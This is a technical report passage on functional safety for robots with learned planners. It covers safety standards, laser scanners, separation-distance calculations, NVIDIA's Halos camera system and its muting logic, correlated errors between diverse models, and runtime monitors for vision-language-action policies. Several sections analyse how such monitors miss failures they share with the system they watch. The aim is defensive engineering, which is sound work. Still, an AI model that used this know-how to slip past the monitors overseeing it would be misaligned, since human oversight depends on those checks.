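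The report describes several ways to control such technology. One is to supervise it with a conventional safety function, which applies constraints that keep the system's behaviour within safe limits, such as a minimum distance to any obstacle. Designers can develop this supervisor under existing standards, whatever class the planner is in. The report also covers mechanisms that detect a problem and switch to another system, and redundancy with diverse models. Because it is a technical report, it gives guidance and sets no requirements.

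### Limits on AI in the next edition of IEC 61508

Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 as not permitting AI, partly because a trained system's specification is only implicit in its training data, engineers cannot review the system as they would ordinary code, and its behaviour may be unpredictable. Morikawa and Matsubara cite a narrower entry, a table in Part 3 that does not recommend AI for fault correction, but also conclude that trained models cannot directly meet the standard's requirements. These objections apply to AI in the safety function and do not prevent a maker from using a learned planner outside it.

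IEC's 2025 draft of Part 1 of the third edition applies to class I software, and to class II software that also meets ISO/IEC TS 22440, a planned technical specification on functional safety and AI. It does not apply to class III software, although designers can still use SILs for the hardware that runs it. The draft of Part 3, on software, refers to the same classes and to TS 22440. A monitor with a simple distance rule would fit within these limits, but a trained person detector would need to qualify as class II.

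IEC's catalogue entry for Part 1 indicates that the new edition relies largely on outside guidance for AI. As of mid-November 2026, voting had closed on Parts 1, 2 and 3, but none had been published. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists the new edition as expected in early 2027.

ISO/IEC TS 22440 appears to be further from completion than the third edition of IEC 61508. Voting on the committee draft of Part 3, which contains application examples, closed on 11 April 2026. The third edition could therefore be published before the full specification that its class II rule depends on.

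### Two readings of "sufficient"

Some engineers take "sufficiently independent" to mean that the monitor must have its own sensor, computer, power supply and path to safe torque off (STO). Others accept shared hardware if the designer can prove that dangerous shared failures are rare enough or always lead to a stop.

The advice in clause 7.4.2.3 to separate functions where practicable favours separate hardware, as do the process industry's reasons for separation, especially the one about changes. A company may update its planner every few weeks, and if the monitor runs on the same computer, each update can change the processor load and memory traffic assumed in the safety argument.

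The standard nevertheless allows sharing, and assessors have certified some common controllers. IEC's draft of Part 3 includes an informative annex on software elements that share one computer. The annex covers spatial independence, which protects each element's memory, and temporal independence, which protects its processor time.

The disagreement is largely about whether anyone can trust the proof of non-interference. In *Separating critical software modules from non-critical software modules*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, Ladkin (2013) agrees that IEC 61508 requires an analysis of non-interference but asks how anyone establishes that the analysts did it well. An assessor can check from a wiring diagram that two computers have separate power supplies. Judging a shared SoC requires detailed knowledge of its caches, memory controllers and clocks, which the chip's maker may not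 fully disclose.

Reading the standards as allowing shared hardware is reasonable for processors and memory if the designer can limit interference and an outside device can stop the robot when the chip fails. That reading is much harder to defend for a camera or a perception model, because a misread scene looks like normal operation and triggers no fault response. Separate computers do not solve this problem if they run similar perception models. An ultrasonic sensor with a simple distance rule might detect a crouching worker whom both models miss, even if the rule ran on the planner's chip.

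## Using the planner's cameras to protect people

The warehouse robot already carries stereo cameras for its learned planner, so a safety monitor that uses the same images adds little hardware. But every fault in those cameras also affects the monitor. The usual alternative is a separate presence sensor, built and certified for protecting people.

### What makes a presence sensor safety-rated

A safety laser scanner sweeps an infrared beam through a flat plane, often at shin height, and measures distance from the time the light takes to return. The designer sets a protective field around the robot. If anything enters this field, the scanner switches off its outputs and the robot stops.

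Part 3 of IEC 61496, the standard for optical and other contactless protective devices, covers laser scanners. The manufacturer must state the detection capability, which is the size of the smallest object that the scanner reliably detects anywhere in the field. A common value is 70 mm, less than the thickness of most lower legs. The test objects include material that reflects only about 2% of the light, so the stated capability also applies to dark trousers. Any large enough object triggers the stop, so the scanner does not have to recognise a person.

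While running, the scanner checks its front window for dirt, and many models also measure a reference surface inside the housing on every turn of the mirror. If a check fails, the scanner switches off its outputs, as it does when it detects a person. It has two outputs, either of which can stop the robot, and it sends brief test pulses on each to detect short circuits. The manufacturer guarantees a maximum response time, often around a tenth of a second.

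A scanner covers only one plane, so it can miss an arm reaching in above that plane. Certified 3D systems monitor a whole volume. In *KoARob*, Bermuth, Poeppel and Reif describe one called FreeMove, from Veo Robotics, which watches a robot cell with several time-of-flight cameras. Each camera has two sensors that the system can check against each other, and the calculations are redundant too. FreeMove sorts what it measures into background, robot, and "person or unknown", so it can stop the robot without recognising that someone is there. However, it cannot distinguish a hand from a head, so it cannot allow contact with a hand while preventing contact with a head.

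IEC 61496 also has a technical specification for stereo cameras. IEC TS 62998 covers sensors that no product standard fits, including combinations of sensors. Under it, the manufacturer specifies what the sensor detects and in what conditions, such as light, rain and dust, and shows that detection remains dependable in them. A manufacturer could in principle use this specification for a detector trained to recognize people, but would need strong evidence that it detects them in all the conditions claimed.

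### A worked separation distance

The protective field has to be large enough for the robot to stop before a person reaches it. ISO 13855 gives the minimum distance. In its 2010 edition, the formula is:

S = K × T + C

K is the person's approach speed, 1,600 mm per second for walking. T is the time from when the person enters the field until the machine stops. C allows for the person reaching beyond the point of detection. For a horizontal field at height H, C is 1,200 mm − 0.4 × H, but at least 850 mm.

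Suppose the warehouse robot is parked with its arm moving, and its scanner is 200 mm above the floor. The scanner takes 80 milliseconds to respond, the safety controller 20 and the arm 400, so T is half a second:

S = 1,600 × 0.5 + (1,200 − 0.4 × 200) = 1,920 mm

The field must extend 1.92 metres beyond the arm's reach, plus an allowance for the scanner's measuring error, often about 10 cm. If the base is moving, the designer also adds the distance it travels before stopping. The 2024 edition has revised terms, so a current design needs its own calculation.

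Every extra tenth of a second adds 16 cm, so the calculation works only if the designer knows the longest time the sensor can take.

### An ordinary camera with a neural network

An ordinary camera has no stated detection capability. Its images go to a neural network, which returns a list of the people it has found. When the list is empty, the rest of the system cannot distinguish between nobody being there and the network having missed someone. A camera with a smeared lens still delivers images. The processing time may depend on what else the computer is doing.

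Engineers can fix some of this with ordinary methods, such as a watchdog timer, a second computer and a check on image quality. It is much harder to make the equivalent of the scanner's 70 mm claim, because a network's ability to detect a person depends on posture, clothing, lighting and background as well as size.

Letting the planner use a safety sensor causes fewer problems than using the planner's cameras for safety. Many safety scanners also send their distance measurements to the navigation software. The planner can use these measurements freely, since the scanner's own outputs will still stop the robot whatever the planner does with the data. The planner still needs other sensors to detect obstacles outside the scanner's plane, or both systems will miss them.

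### Faults that reach the planner and the monitor together

| Fault | Effect when both use the same cameras | What can reveal it or cover for it |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt or condensation | Both lose the same part of the view | A check on sharpness and contrast |
| Glare | Both lose a worker in front of a bright doorway | A radar, or a camera facing another way |
| Darkness | Both work from a dim, noisy image | A sensor that supplies its own light |
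| Frozen frame | Both act on a past scene | A frame counter generated inside the camera |
| Late frame | Both place a walking worker too far back | A timestamp from the moment of exposure |
| Calibration drift | Both calculate the same wrong distance | Comparison with a sensor on another mount |
| Occlusion | Neither has an image of the worker | A sensor in another place |

Small calibration errors in stereo cameras can cause significant depth errors. The depth error is roughly Z² × δ / B, where Z is the distance to the person, δ is the angle by which one camera has turned relative to the other, and B is the gap between them. With a gap of 12 cm, a turn of a tenth of a degree changes the measured distance to a person 3 metres away by about 13 cm. If the error makes the person seem farther away, the planner leaves too little room and the monitor stops the robot too late.

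*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts the faults of cameras, lidar and radar into five categories by cause: hardware, environmental, calibration, software and synergistic. Its toolkit adds 94 kinds of simulated fault to recorded sensor data. The toolkit can delay a camera frame by one to eight frames, which is 0.1 to 0.8 seconds at ten frames per second. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers between 16 cm and 1.3 metres in that time.

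A robot with several kinds of sensor can often cope with environmental faults. Low sun may blind a camera while a radar continues to measure distances. Two identical cameras side by side would give much less protection, since the same sun blinds both. Possenti and colleagues argue that even a mix of cameras, lidar and radar may not cover three of their categories:

- Software faults, such as frozen or late frames, corrupt the data before the robot combines its sensors. In the toolkit, a camera with a silent driver failure keeps delivering its last good frame, while a lidar with the same fault delivers an empty scan, which is easier to notice.
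- Calibration faults leave each sensor apparently healthy but place its measurements in the wrong position. Giving more weight to one sensor does not correct the offset.
- Synergistic faults combine causes. Moisture may enter a cracked lens and scatter light in a pattern that resembles normal variation in the scene, so a detector designed for single faults may miss it.

They recommend different checks for different causes, such as comparing sensors to find calibration errors and checking timestamps and frame order to find software faults. They base their argument on a literature review and simulated examples, and they have not measured how often redundancy fails in each category. The software category excludes perception model errors, such as overlooking a crouching worker.

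### Trials of learned human detection

Bermuth and colleagues at the University of Augsburg tested whether trained models could detect people well enough to stop an industrial arm. The arm moved returned parcels from a pallet to a table, where a person opened and sorted them. Five stereo cameras on an overhead frame watched the person, and the robot stopped if a safety margin around the person overlapped the space the robot occupied. The margin differed for the head, torso and hands.

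Three models estimated the positions of the person's joints. Two used colour images and combined the views from several cameras. The third also used depth images and could locate a person with one camera. The researchers chose different designs so that one model might detect a person the others missed.

The evaluation used 1,100 labelled images of ten people. In the table, a person counts as found if the model's average joint error is below the stated limit.

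| Model | People found within 500 mm | People found within 100 mm | Images processed per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoxelKeypointFusion (colour) | 99.6% | 90.2% | 6.2 |
| PlaneSweepPosePlus (colour) | 99.3% | 94.8% | 8.6 |
| SimpleDepthPose (colour and depth) | 100% | 51.3% | 22.7 |

The depth model missed nobody but was the least precise of the three, and 11.1% of its detections did not match a real person. None of the three located every joint to within half a metre.

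The researchers then tried two ways of combining the models. In the first, the robot stopped unless all three models agreed on the number of people and the approximate positions of their joints. This would have stopped it in 21% of the images. In the second, the system treated every joint position that any model predicted as occupied. A 30 cm margin around each predicted joint covered all the real ones, but about 12% of the predicted joints were more than half a metre from a real one. The second method allows closer work but causes some unnecessary stops.

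Bermuth and colleagues describe the combined system as 100% reliable over the short test. At ten images per second, the test's 1,100 images cover less than two minutes of work. Even if every image were an independent trial, zero misses in 1,100 would still be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 0.27%, at 95% confidence. Consecutive images are very similar, so the real uncertainty is larger. The models also drafted the labels, which people then corrected.

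The trial shows that using different models together can catch some of the detections that a single model misses. It is weaker evidence about common-cause failures, because all three models used the same five cameras. Those cameras did not take their pictures at the same instant, which reduced accuracy when people moved quickly. The researchers suggest controlling clothing and lighting and adding cameras to reduce occlusion. That is feasible in a fixed work cell, but a mobile robot has to handle whatever clothing, lighting and occlusion it encounters in the aisle.

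Processing time would also enlarge the protective distance. Running the three models one after another on the test's graphics card would take about 0.32 seconds per set of images, compared with 0.08 seconds for the scanner in the worked example. A person would walk another 39 cm in the extra time. The system might still let people work closer to the robot overall, because it locates their hands and so may not need the allowance for reaching, which is more than a metre.

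The researchers rate their own system as category B, the most basic structure in ISO 13849. The system merges the three models into one channel, has no redundancy in the distance check, and detects fewer than 60% of its dangerous faults. Certification would require much longer tests, which the researchers propose running where other sensors already protect people or where the robot cannot cause serious injury.

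Bermuth and colleagues report that earlier trials had worse results. A 2019 system by Costanzo and colleagues, which used both thermal and ordinary cameras, missed at least 4% of people. A 2022 system by Amaya-Mejía and colleagues, which detected heads from above, found 91.5% of the people in the danger zone.

These percentages do not translate directly into accidents, because a detector has several chances to find a person who is walking towards the robot. If misses were independent, a detector that misses a person in 4% of images would miss five times in a row only about once in ten million attempts. But a crouching worker looks almost the same a tenth of a second later, so one miss makes the next much more likely. A useful trial would therefore count encounters in which the robot stopped too late, rather than individual missed images.

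### From camera to command in Halos Outside-In Safety

A robot maker can also use cameras that are not on the robot. NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* calls safety from onboard sensors "inside-out" and safety from cameras in the building "outside-in". NVIDIA argues that walls, loads and moving vehicles block a robot's own view. Its Halos Outside-In Safety Blueprint is a set of software components that a company can adapt to its own site. The building's cameras have different mounts, lenses and positions from the planner's, so a knock to the robot's mast or dirt on its lens does not affect them.

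A camera frame passes through the following steps:

1. A neural network detects people and vehicles in the video, and tracking software follows them.
2. The perception software compares their positions with zones and lines that the installer has marked, and publishes a message when, for example, a person enters a restricted zone.
3. Another program matches the message against a list of rules and turns it into a safety event.
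4. The Safety Event Integrator combines events that seem to have the same cause. NVIDIA's *Safety Event Integrator (SEI)* describes matching by time, place and other attributes, with the most severe events sent on first.
5. The Safety Decision Maker checks the message for corruption, age and gaps in the sequence, and selects a command.
6. A receiver on the robot's side acknowledges the command and passes it on. In NVIDIA's example for Agility's humanoid Digit, the receiver collects commands for 100 milliseconds and applies the most cautious one, so a stop overrides a command to slow down.

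The main published example is the forklift that stops needlessly inside trailers. The system mutes the forklift's onboard safety sensors, meaning it temporarily disables their protection, when it finds no people nearby. Under the rule in NVIDIA's *Integration Guide*, the Decision Maker sends the mute command if the forklift is in the trailer, the count of people in the trailer is zero, and nobody is in the restricted zone at the entrance. Otherwise it sends the unmute command.

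If building cameras only add extra stops, the forklift's own protection still works when they miss a person. But while that protection is muted, only the cameras and the planner can prevent a collision. ISO 13849-1 allows muting only if other means keep people safe in the meantime, so the camera system must be about as dependable as the protection it switches off.

The person count is one weak point. If two workers walk into the trailer side by side and the cameras detect only the nearer one, the count rises only to one. When one worker leaves, it returns to zero, and the system can mute the forklift's protection while the other is still inside. This can happen even with sharp images and no message errors. A camera inside the trailer could reveal the mistake if the installer changed the logic to use current detections as well as the count.

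Lost communication can also be a problem. The Decision Maker sends regular signals to the receiver. According to NVIDIA's *Deployment Guide*, the receiver counts the first missed signal after 5 seconds and each further one after another 5.5 seconds. By default, it raises a fault after ten missed signals, which takes about 55 seconds. If the link failed while protection was muted, protection could presumably stay muted for that long, unless the forklift's own controller had a shorter timeout.

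NVIDIA provides the forklift program as a reference, and NVIDIA's *Safety Decision Maker (SDM)* leaves the final logic to the company that installs the system. TÜV Rheinland, a testing and certification company, has inspected the safety concept for the trailer example. Version 1.3 of the software is an early-access release, and its *Release Notes* warn that some features are not ready for production.

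### What the camera-health monitor can miss

Halos includes a Safety AI Monitor that checks whether each camera still delivers a usable picture. According to NVIDIA's *Safety AI Monitor (SAIM)*, the monitor learns a camera's normal brightness, contrast, sharpness, detail and colour, then compares live images with that reference. It can detect a blocked or fogged lens, lost focus, abnormal lighting, a lost stream and corrupted video. At start-up it treats every camera as untrustworthy until a run of images has passed the checks.

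The monitor reads the same video streams as the perception software. This is appropriate for checking the streams, but it gives the monitor no separate information about where people are. If the neural network fails to detect a worker in a clean image, all the measured properties of the image are normal and the monitor raises no alarm.

The monitor could also miss some camera faults. A camera that has turned a few degrees may produce an image of normal brightness and sharpness while its zones cover the wrong part of the floor. NVIDIA tells installers to repeat the learning step after moving a camera, but they may not know when one has been knocked by accident. A frozen image might also pass if the stream continued and each repeated frame had a new timestamp. The documentation does not list repeated frames among the problems the monitor detects.

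The first of NVIDIA's two answers to poor perception is to fall back on the forklift's own protection. If a light goes out or steam obscures a camera, the health monitor raises an alarm and the Decision Maker reactivates the onboard safety functions. This is a sound response to faults the monitor detects, but it does not activate when the system overlooks a worker in a clear image.

The fallback in the reference programs is also narrower than this description suggests. According to the NVIDIA integration guide, the system locks in its safe state if all the cameras fail. If only one camera fails the health check, the Decision Maker discards that camera's events and continues with the others. Suppose a worker walks into the trailer while the only camera covering the entrance is fogged. The system discards the crossing event, and the count may still be zero once the lens clears.

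A separate monitor checks the perception software, but it is a preview feature that NVIDIA says must not trigger a safe state. When the monitor reports a fault, the reference programs stop acting on new events, so a forklift's muted protection might not reactivate when a worker arrives.

NVIDIA's second answer is to combine several cameras. A worker hidden from one camera by a pallet may be visible to another, and a second camera can also compensate for dirt or glare on the first. This addresses missed people better than the first answer does, especially if the cameras view the area from opposite sides. It helps less if every camera feeds the same neural network and that network does not recognise a worker's posture or clothing from any angle. Halos can accept events from redundant perception pipelines, but even separately built models can make some of the same mistakes.

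Halos combines data from several cameras and forwards an event only if it meets a confidence threshold. A high threshold is cautious when the system is deciding that an area is clear, but it can delay or suppress a warning that a person is present if only one camera supports it. A safer rule would allow muting only when every camera agrees that the area is clear, although false detections would then interrupt more work.

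In the 3D version of the perception software, the network combines data from several cameras before it produces any events. According to the NVIDIA deployment guide, these events do not identify which cameras contributed to them. The system therefore cannot mark an event as untrustworthy when one of those cameras fails its health check.

The software includes a preview of a regression-testing tool that can check for missed people in simulation. The tool compares the true positions of simulated workers with the system's decisions and records whether each alarm started and ended at the right time. An installer could use it to test two people entering together or a worker crouching behind cargo. NVIDIA's announcement gives no miss rate for the trailer example, so a buyer would need results from such tests, and from trials in real trailers, before relying on the muting function.

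A designer may not need to mute all the onboard protection, because many safety scanners can switch between protective fields of different shapes. The building cameras could make it possible for the scanner to use a narrower field inside the trailer. The walls would then no longer cause stops, and the scanner would still protect anyone directly in front of the forklift.

### Human detection on Agility's Digit

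NVIDIA says that its inspection laboratory is checking the safety software, AI components and cybersecurity of Agility's Digit against requirements that include IEC 61508, ISO 13849 and ISO/IEC TR 5469. An independent certifier would then assess the complete system. NVIDIA does not say in its announcement which sensors Digit's human-detection system uses, whether the planner shares them, or how often the detection system misses people.

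The Halos example with Digit is a separate demonstration using building cameras. It signals the robot to slow down when a person is between one and two metres away and to stop when the person is closer than that. NVIDIA labels it a preview and specifies a synthetic dataset from four simulated cameras, so it is not evidence of how well Digit detects real people.

One metre is also a short distance for such a stop. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers it in 0.63 seconds, and image processing, communication and the robot's stopping time must all fit within that. If Digit is walking towards the person at one metre per second, the time falls to 0.38 seconds. The earlier command to slow down helps, but a site would have to calculate its own distances from measured stopping times.

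## Why separately built perception models make the same mistakes

A robot maker could buy the planner's perception model from one company and the monitor's from another, hoping that each detects the people the other misses. Software engineers tried a similar idea, called N-version programming, in the late 1970s. Separate teams write versions of one program from the same specification, all the versions run on the same inputs, and a voter outputs the majority answer. The calculated gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

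### Knight and Leveson's experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from simulated radar reflections, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from every version. The researchers then ran all the versions on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

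Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, and on some inputs eight of them failed at once.

The researchers' later paper, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, gives average failure rates of 0.0007 for single versions and 0.00004 for sets of three with a majority vote. Voting made failures about 18 times rarer. If the versions had failed independently, two of three would have failed at a rate of roughly 3 × 0.0007², or 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, and voting would have made failures nearly 500 times rarer.

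The critics were mostly Algirdas Avizienis, one of the method's originators, and his former students. They blamed the result on classroom programmers, a casual development process and too little testing. In their own experiment at UCLA, they had removed 82 faults from six versions before acceptance and found only one identical pair. Knight and Leveson replied that a voter fails when versions go wrong on the same input, even if their faults differ. Many of the coincident failures in their own programs came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the code. They also found no sign that the UCLA experiment had tested for independence. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics did test for it, with 20 programs and 921,000 inputs, and also rejected independence.

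For this one problem, the data rule out the assumption that versions fail independently at the 99% confidence level, but they also show that extra versions help. Unrelated faults can make perception models fail together too. One detector might miss a crouching worker because its training images contain few crouching people, and another because it discards any shape shorter than a metre. Both would miss the worker, even though an engineer comparing them would find no common flaw.

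### Why some inputs defeat everyone

Eckhardt and Lee explained such results in 1985 with a model that Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies to AI systems that check one another. Let θ(x) be the probability that a separately developed program or model fails on input x. This is the difficulty of x. Two models that have nothing to do with each other both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives:

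Pr(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

If two models failed independently, the probability that both fail on the same input would be the square of the mean failure probability. The actual probability equals that square plus the variance of the failure probability across inputs. Joint failures are therefore more common than they would be under independence whenever some inputs are harder than others, even if the developers shared no data, code or advice.

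Suppose 99% of scenes are easy, with a miss rate of 10⁻⁴, and 1% are hard, with a miss rate of 0.5. A hard scene might show a worker crouching behind a pallet in dim light.

- The mean miss rate is 0.99 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 0.0051. Its square, the joint miss rate under independence, is 2.6 × 10⁻⁵.
- The actual joint miss rate is 0.99 × 10⁻⁸ + 0.01 × 0.25, or about 2.5 × 10⁻³.

The two models miss the same person almost 100 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Each model alone misses about one person in 200, but when the planner's model misses someone, the monitor's model misses the same person 49% of the time (0.0025 / 0.0051). This is because almost all of the planner's model's misses happen in hard scenes, where the monitor's model misses half the people.

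Nearly all the joint misses come from hard scenes, so perfecting both models on easy scenes would barely reduce them. Halving both models' miss rates on hard scenes would cut joint misses to about a quarter. Better lighting that made half of the hard scenes easy would roughly halve joint misses, but the probability that one model misses when the other does would stay at about 49%.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model to versions that developers build by deliberately different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, a(x) and b(x):

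Pr(both fail) = mean of a × mean of b + covariance of a and b

The covariance is positive if the same inputs are hard for both methods, but it can be negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Suppose an ordinary camera has trouble in dim scenes and a thermal camera has trouble in hot ones, where people stand out less from their surroundings. Dim scenes and hot scenes each make up 1% of the total, and the miss rates are the same as before. If no scene is both dim and hot, the joint miss rate is about 10⁻⁶, roughly 25 times lower than it would be if the two cameras' misses were independent.

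This advantage is fragile. If just one in ten of the dim scenes is also hot, the joint miss rate rises to 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, about ten times what it would be if the misses were independent. A designer who relies on two kinds of sensor therefore has to look for conditions in which both fail.

Ghanem proposes a ratio that measures the effect and can be calculated without knowing how difficult each input is. For a planner and a monitor, it would be the monitor's miss rate on the planner's errors divided by its miss rate on errors that testers chose without regard to the planner. A ratio of 1 means independence, and the ratio is about 96 in the example with one set of hard scenes.

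### Measured correlation between image classifiers

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help…*, measured how often pairs of small neural networks fail on the same image. The networks either recognised handwritten letters or sorted small photographs into ten classes, such as animals and vehicles. The researchers varied whether the two networks had the same training images, architecture (two or three convolutional layers) and method of setting initial weights, and ran each combination ten times.

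The table gives the correlation between the two networks' errors. Zero means no correlation, and 1 means that the networks always fail together.

| What the two networks had in common | Letters | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Training images, architecture and initialisation | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Training images only | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Architecture and initialisation only | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| None of these | 0.58 | 0.65 |

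Changing the architecture made almost no difference. Separate training images helped somewhat, but even the most diverse pairs had a correlation of about 0.6. The models in those pairs were still trained on halves of one image collection, with the same labels. Two companies with their own images might get a lower correlation, unless both start from the same public datasets.

The networks' confidence was little help in finding the errors they shared. When the researchers sorted the images by how uncertain the two networks were, errors were least correlated, at about 0.25, among the most uncertain images and coincided almost perfectly where both networks were confident. Confident errors were presumably few, but a confidence threshold would let them through.

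Gottschalk and colleagues also show what correlation does to a pair of models that each fail with the same small probability p:

Pr(both fail) ≈ correlation × p + p²

If each model misses one person in 1,000 and the correlation is 0.6, both miss the same person about six times in 10,000. Under independence it would be once in a million. The conditional miss probability is also about 0.6, so the second model finds only four in ten of the people the first one misses. Even a correlation of 0.01 would make joint misses 11 times as frequent as independence. (The conditional miss probability is close to the correlation only when the two models have similar miss rates.)

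The correlation of 0.6 is only illustrative for detectors that miss one person in 1,000. The most diverse networks in the experiment were wrong on about 10% of the letters and 34% of the photographs, and nobody knows whether the same correlation holds between detectors that are much more reliable. The earlier example of easy and hard scenes implies a correlation of 0.49, so ordinary differences in scene difficulty can produce a value in this range.

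The researchers then tried to train pairs of networks to fail on different images by penalising each network for giving weight to a wrong answer that the other had chosen. On the letters, a mild penalty lowered the correlation to about 0.5 and raised the accuracy of the pair's combined answer from 93.5% to almost 94.5%. The heaviest penalty brought the correlation below 0.3, but apparently the easiest way for the networks to avoid each other's mistakes was to make more of their own, and their average accuracy fell from 91% to 72%.

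Different inputs reduced the correlation more. When five networks each saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, the correlation was about 0.25. Each network was right on 70% to 82% of the digits, but at least one of the five was right on 97%. Similarly, a robot that stops when any of its models detects a person would miss fewer people, but it would also make more false stops. The experiment used synthetic views of digits, so it cannot show how much adding radar or lidar to a camera would help. Carmakers have studied that question more directly.

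It is hard to prove that two models are independent enough. If each model misses one person in 1,000, the correlation between their misses must be about 0.001 or less for the pair to come near one joint miss in a million. By Gottschalk and colleagues' formula, showing a correlation that low takes roughly three million labelled examples, about as many as testing the pair's joint miss rate directly. Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about ordinary software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, finding that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the highest levels of reliability.

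### Language models and the programs they write

Results from small classifiers in 2021 are weak evidence about the large models in current robots. The most extensive data on large models come from language models. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 of them in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). When two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of multiple-choice questions, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another set, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies and with different architectures.

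*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trend among 130 models. Its measure of similarity corrects for the agreement that two accurate models reach simply by being right. Among groups of similarly accurate models from different developers, the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Harder questions accounted for little of the trend, which suggests that varying difficulty, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, is not the whole explanation. Similar training data could also contribute.

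Neither result gives a conditional miss probability, the chance that one model misses a worker when the other does. Kim's percentages measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. A robot's safety monitor fails if it misses the worker, whether it mistakes the worker for a pallet or a shadow. Both studies predate the models of 2026, so the trend may have changed.

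There are reasons to expect something similar in vision. Goel and colleagues cite earlier work showing that vision models' internal representations grew more alike as the models improved. Many developers also train on the same public image collections.

Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) offer some contrary evidence in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*. They trained several kinds of classifier on the same photographs. The errors of two convolutional networks correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with those of simpler methods such as logistic regression. Correlation was also more widespread among the language models they tested than among the image classifiers. A monitor that uses a substantially different method may therefore share fewer errors with the planner than another neural network would. However, the classifiers were deliberately quick and inaccurate, with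 only 2,000 training images each, and none of these studies tested person detectors.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) also repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment, using 48 versions of the same interceptor program written by coding agents with 23 models and in three programming languages. On average, a single version failed on 387 of one million inputs, and a majority vote among three versions failed on 131. Voting reduced failures only about threefold, compared with about 18-fold for the students' programs in the original experiment.

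*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), by Nogueira and colleagues, covers a wider range of tasks, with 224 problems, 12 models and five programming languages. A majority vote among five versions produced less than half the gain it would have if the versions had failed independently. According to Ghanem, the choice of models mattered far more than the choice of programming language or prompt.

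Ghanem also notes that failures in the interceptor programs clustered where the specification was hard or ambiguous. A person detector's specification includes the instructions for labeling its training images. If two suppliers' instructions both leave out workers who are mostly hidden behind shelves, both detectors will learn to ignore those workers, however different their networks are.

### Monitors for vision-language-action policies

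Some robots now use a vision-language-action model, also called a policy, as their learned planner. In 2026, researchers published several methods for monitoring a policy while it runs. Some use the policy's activations, the intermediate numbers its network computes as it turns images into motion. Others run a separate model on the camera images.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of monitor on the policy π0.5 in *Progress Probes P²*. Their own monitor is a probe, a weighted sum of the policy's activations that estimates how much of the task remains. It raises an alarm when the robot falls too far behind the usual schedule. They fit the probe only to successful runs. They compared it with SAFE, which also reads activations, and with Robometer, a separate vision-language model with four billion parameters.

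The test covered 600 simulated runs, half of which failed. The table shows the share of failed runs in which each monitor raised no alarm. Each monitor was set to raise a false alarm in 5% of successful runs.

| Monitor | Reads | Failures missed | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | Policy's activations | 36% | 0.03 ms |
| SAFE, simpler version | Policy's activations | 23% | 0.12 ms |
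| SAFE, version with memory | Policy's activations | 28% | 0.18 ms |
| Robometer, as released | Camera images | 67% | 550 ms |
| Robometer, after further training | Camera images | 28% | 550 ms |

These percentages are conditional miss probabilities, because the policy had already failed in every case. They show no clear advantage for the separate model. Robometer matched the better activation monitors only after training on 600 runs of these tasks, half of them failures. It also takes 550 milliseconds per check, long enough for a person walking at 1.6 metres per second to cover 88 centimetres.

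Sharing can even help detect failures. A probe fitted to PaliGemma, the vision-language model on which π0.5 is built, distinguished failed runs from successful ones less well than the probe on π0.5 itself. Training on robot motion seems to give the policy information about its own progress that a general model lacks.

The test is less informative about perception errors. If a policy represents the scene correctly but fumbles a grasp, its activations may reveal the problem. If its network does not register a crouching worker, the activations may contain no information about the worker for a probe to detect. A separate model could still detect the worker from the same images, unless it has the same weakness.

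Trials on a real arm hint at this problem. When the robot poured coffee beans, the probe did worse than chance at telling failed moments from successful ones. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that a few spilled beans are too small a change to affect the activations much. But another monitor that reads the same activations did fairly well on that task, and so did the probe when they fitted it to other tasks. With only 20 runs of each task, the explanation remains a guess.

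*Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) checks each short sequence of motions before the robot carries it out. The checker adds two small output stages to the frozen network of a robot foundation model, so it misses whatever that network fails to perceive. It accepted only 2% of the invalid actions in a simulated test set, but in full simulated tasks it raised the policy's success rate only from 31% to 38%. The researchers use "safety" to mean a score for expected task reward, with penalties for collisions and dropped objects.

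By contrast, *RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) uses a monitor separate from the policy. The monitor is a vision-language model that receives only the instruction and the camera images, and it reports the current phase of the task, a failure, or completion. The system completed 35 of 40 real packing trials and never triggered a recovery by mistake.

Even this monitor is less independent than its design suggests. It uses camera images, so a smeared lens could affect both it and the policy. It also learned from 25 hours of robot recordings that the company collected while developing policies. If the policy learned from the same recordings, the two share training data, which was the factor that mattered most in the experiments with small classifiers.

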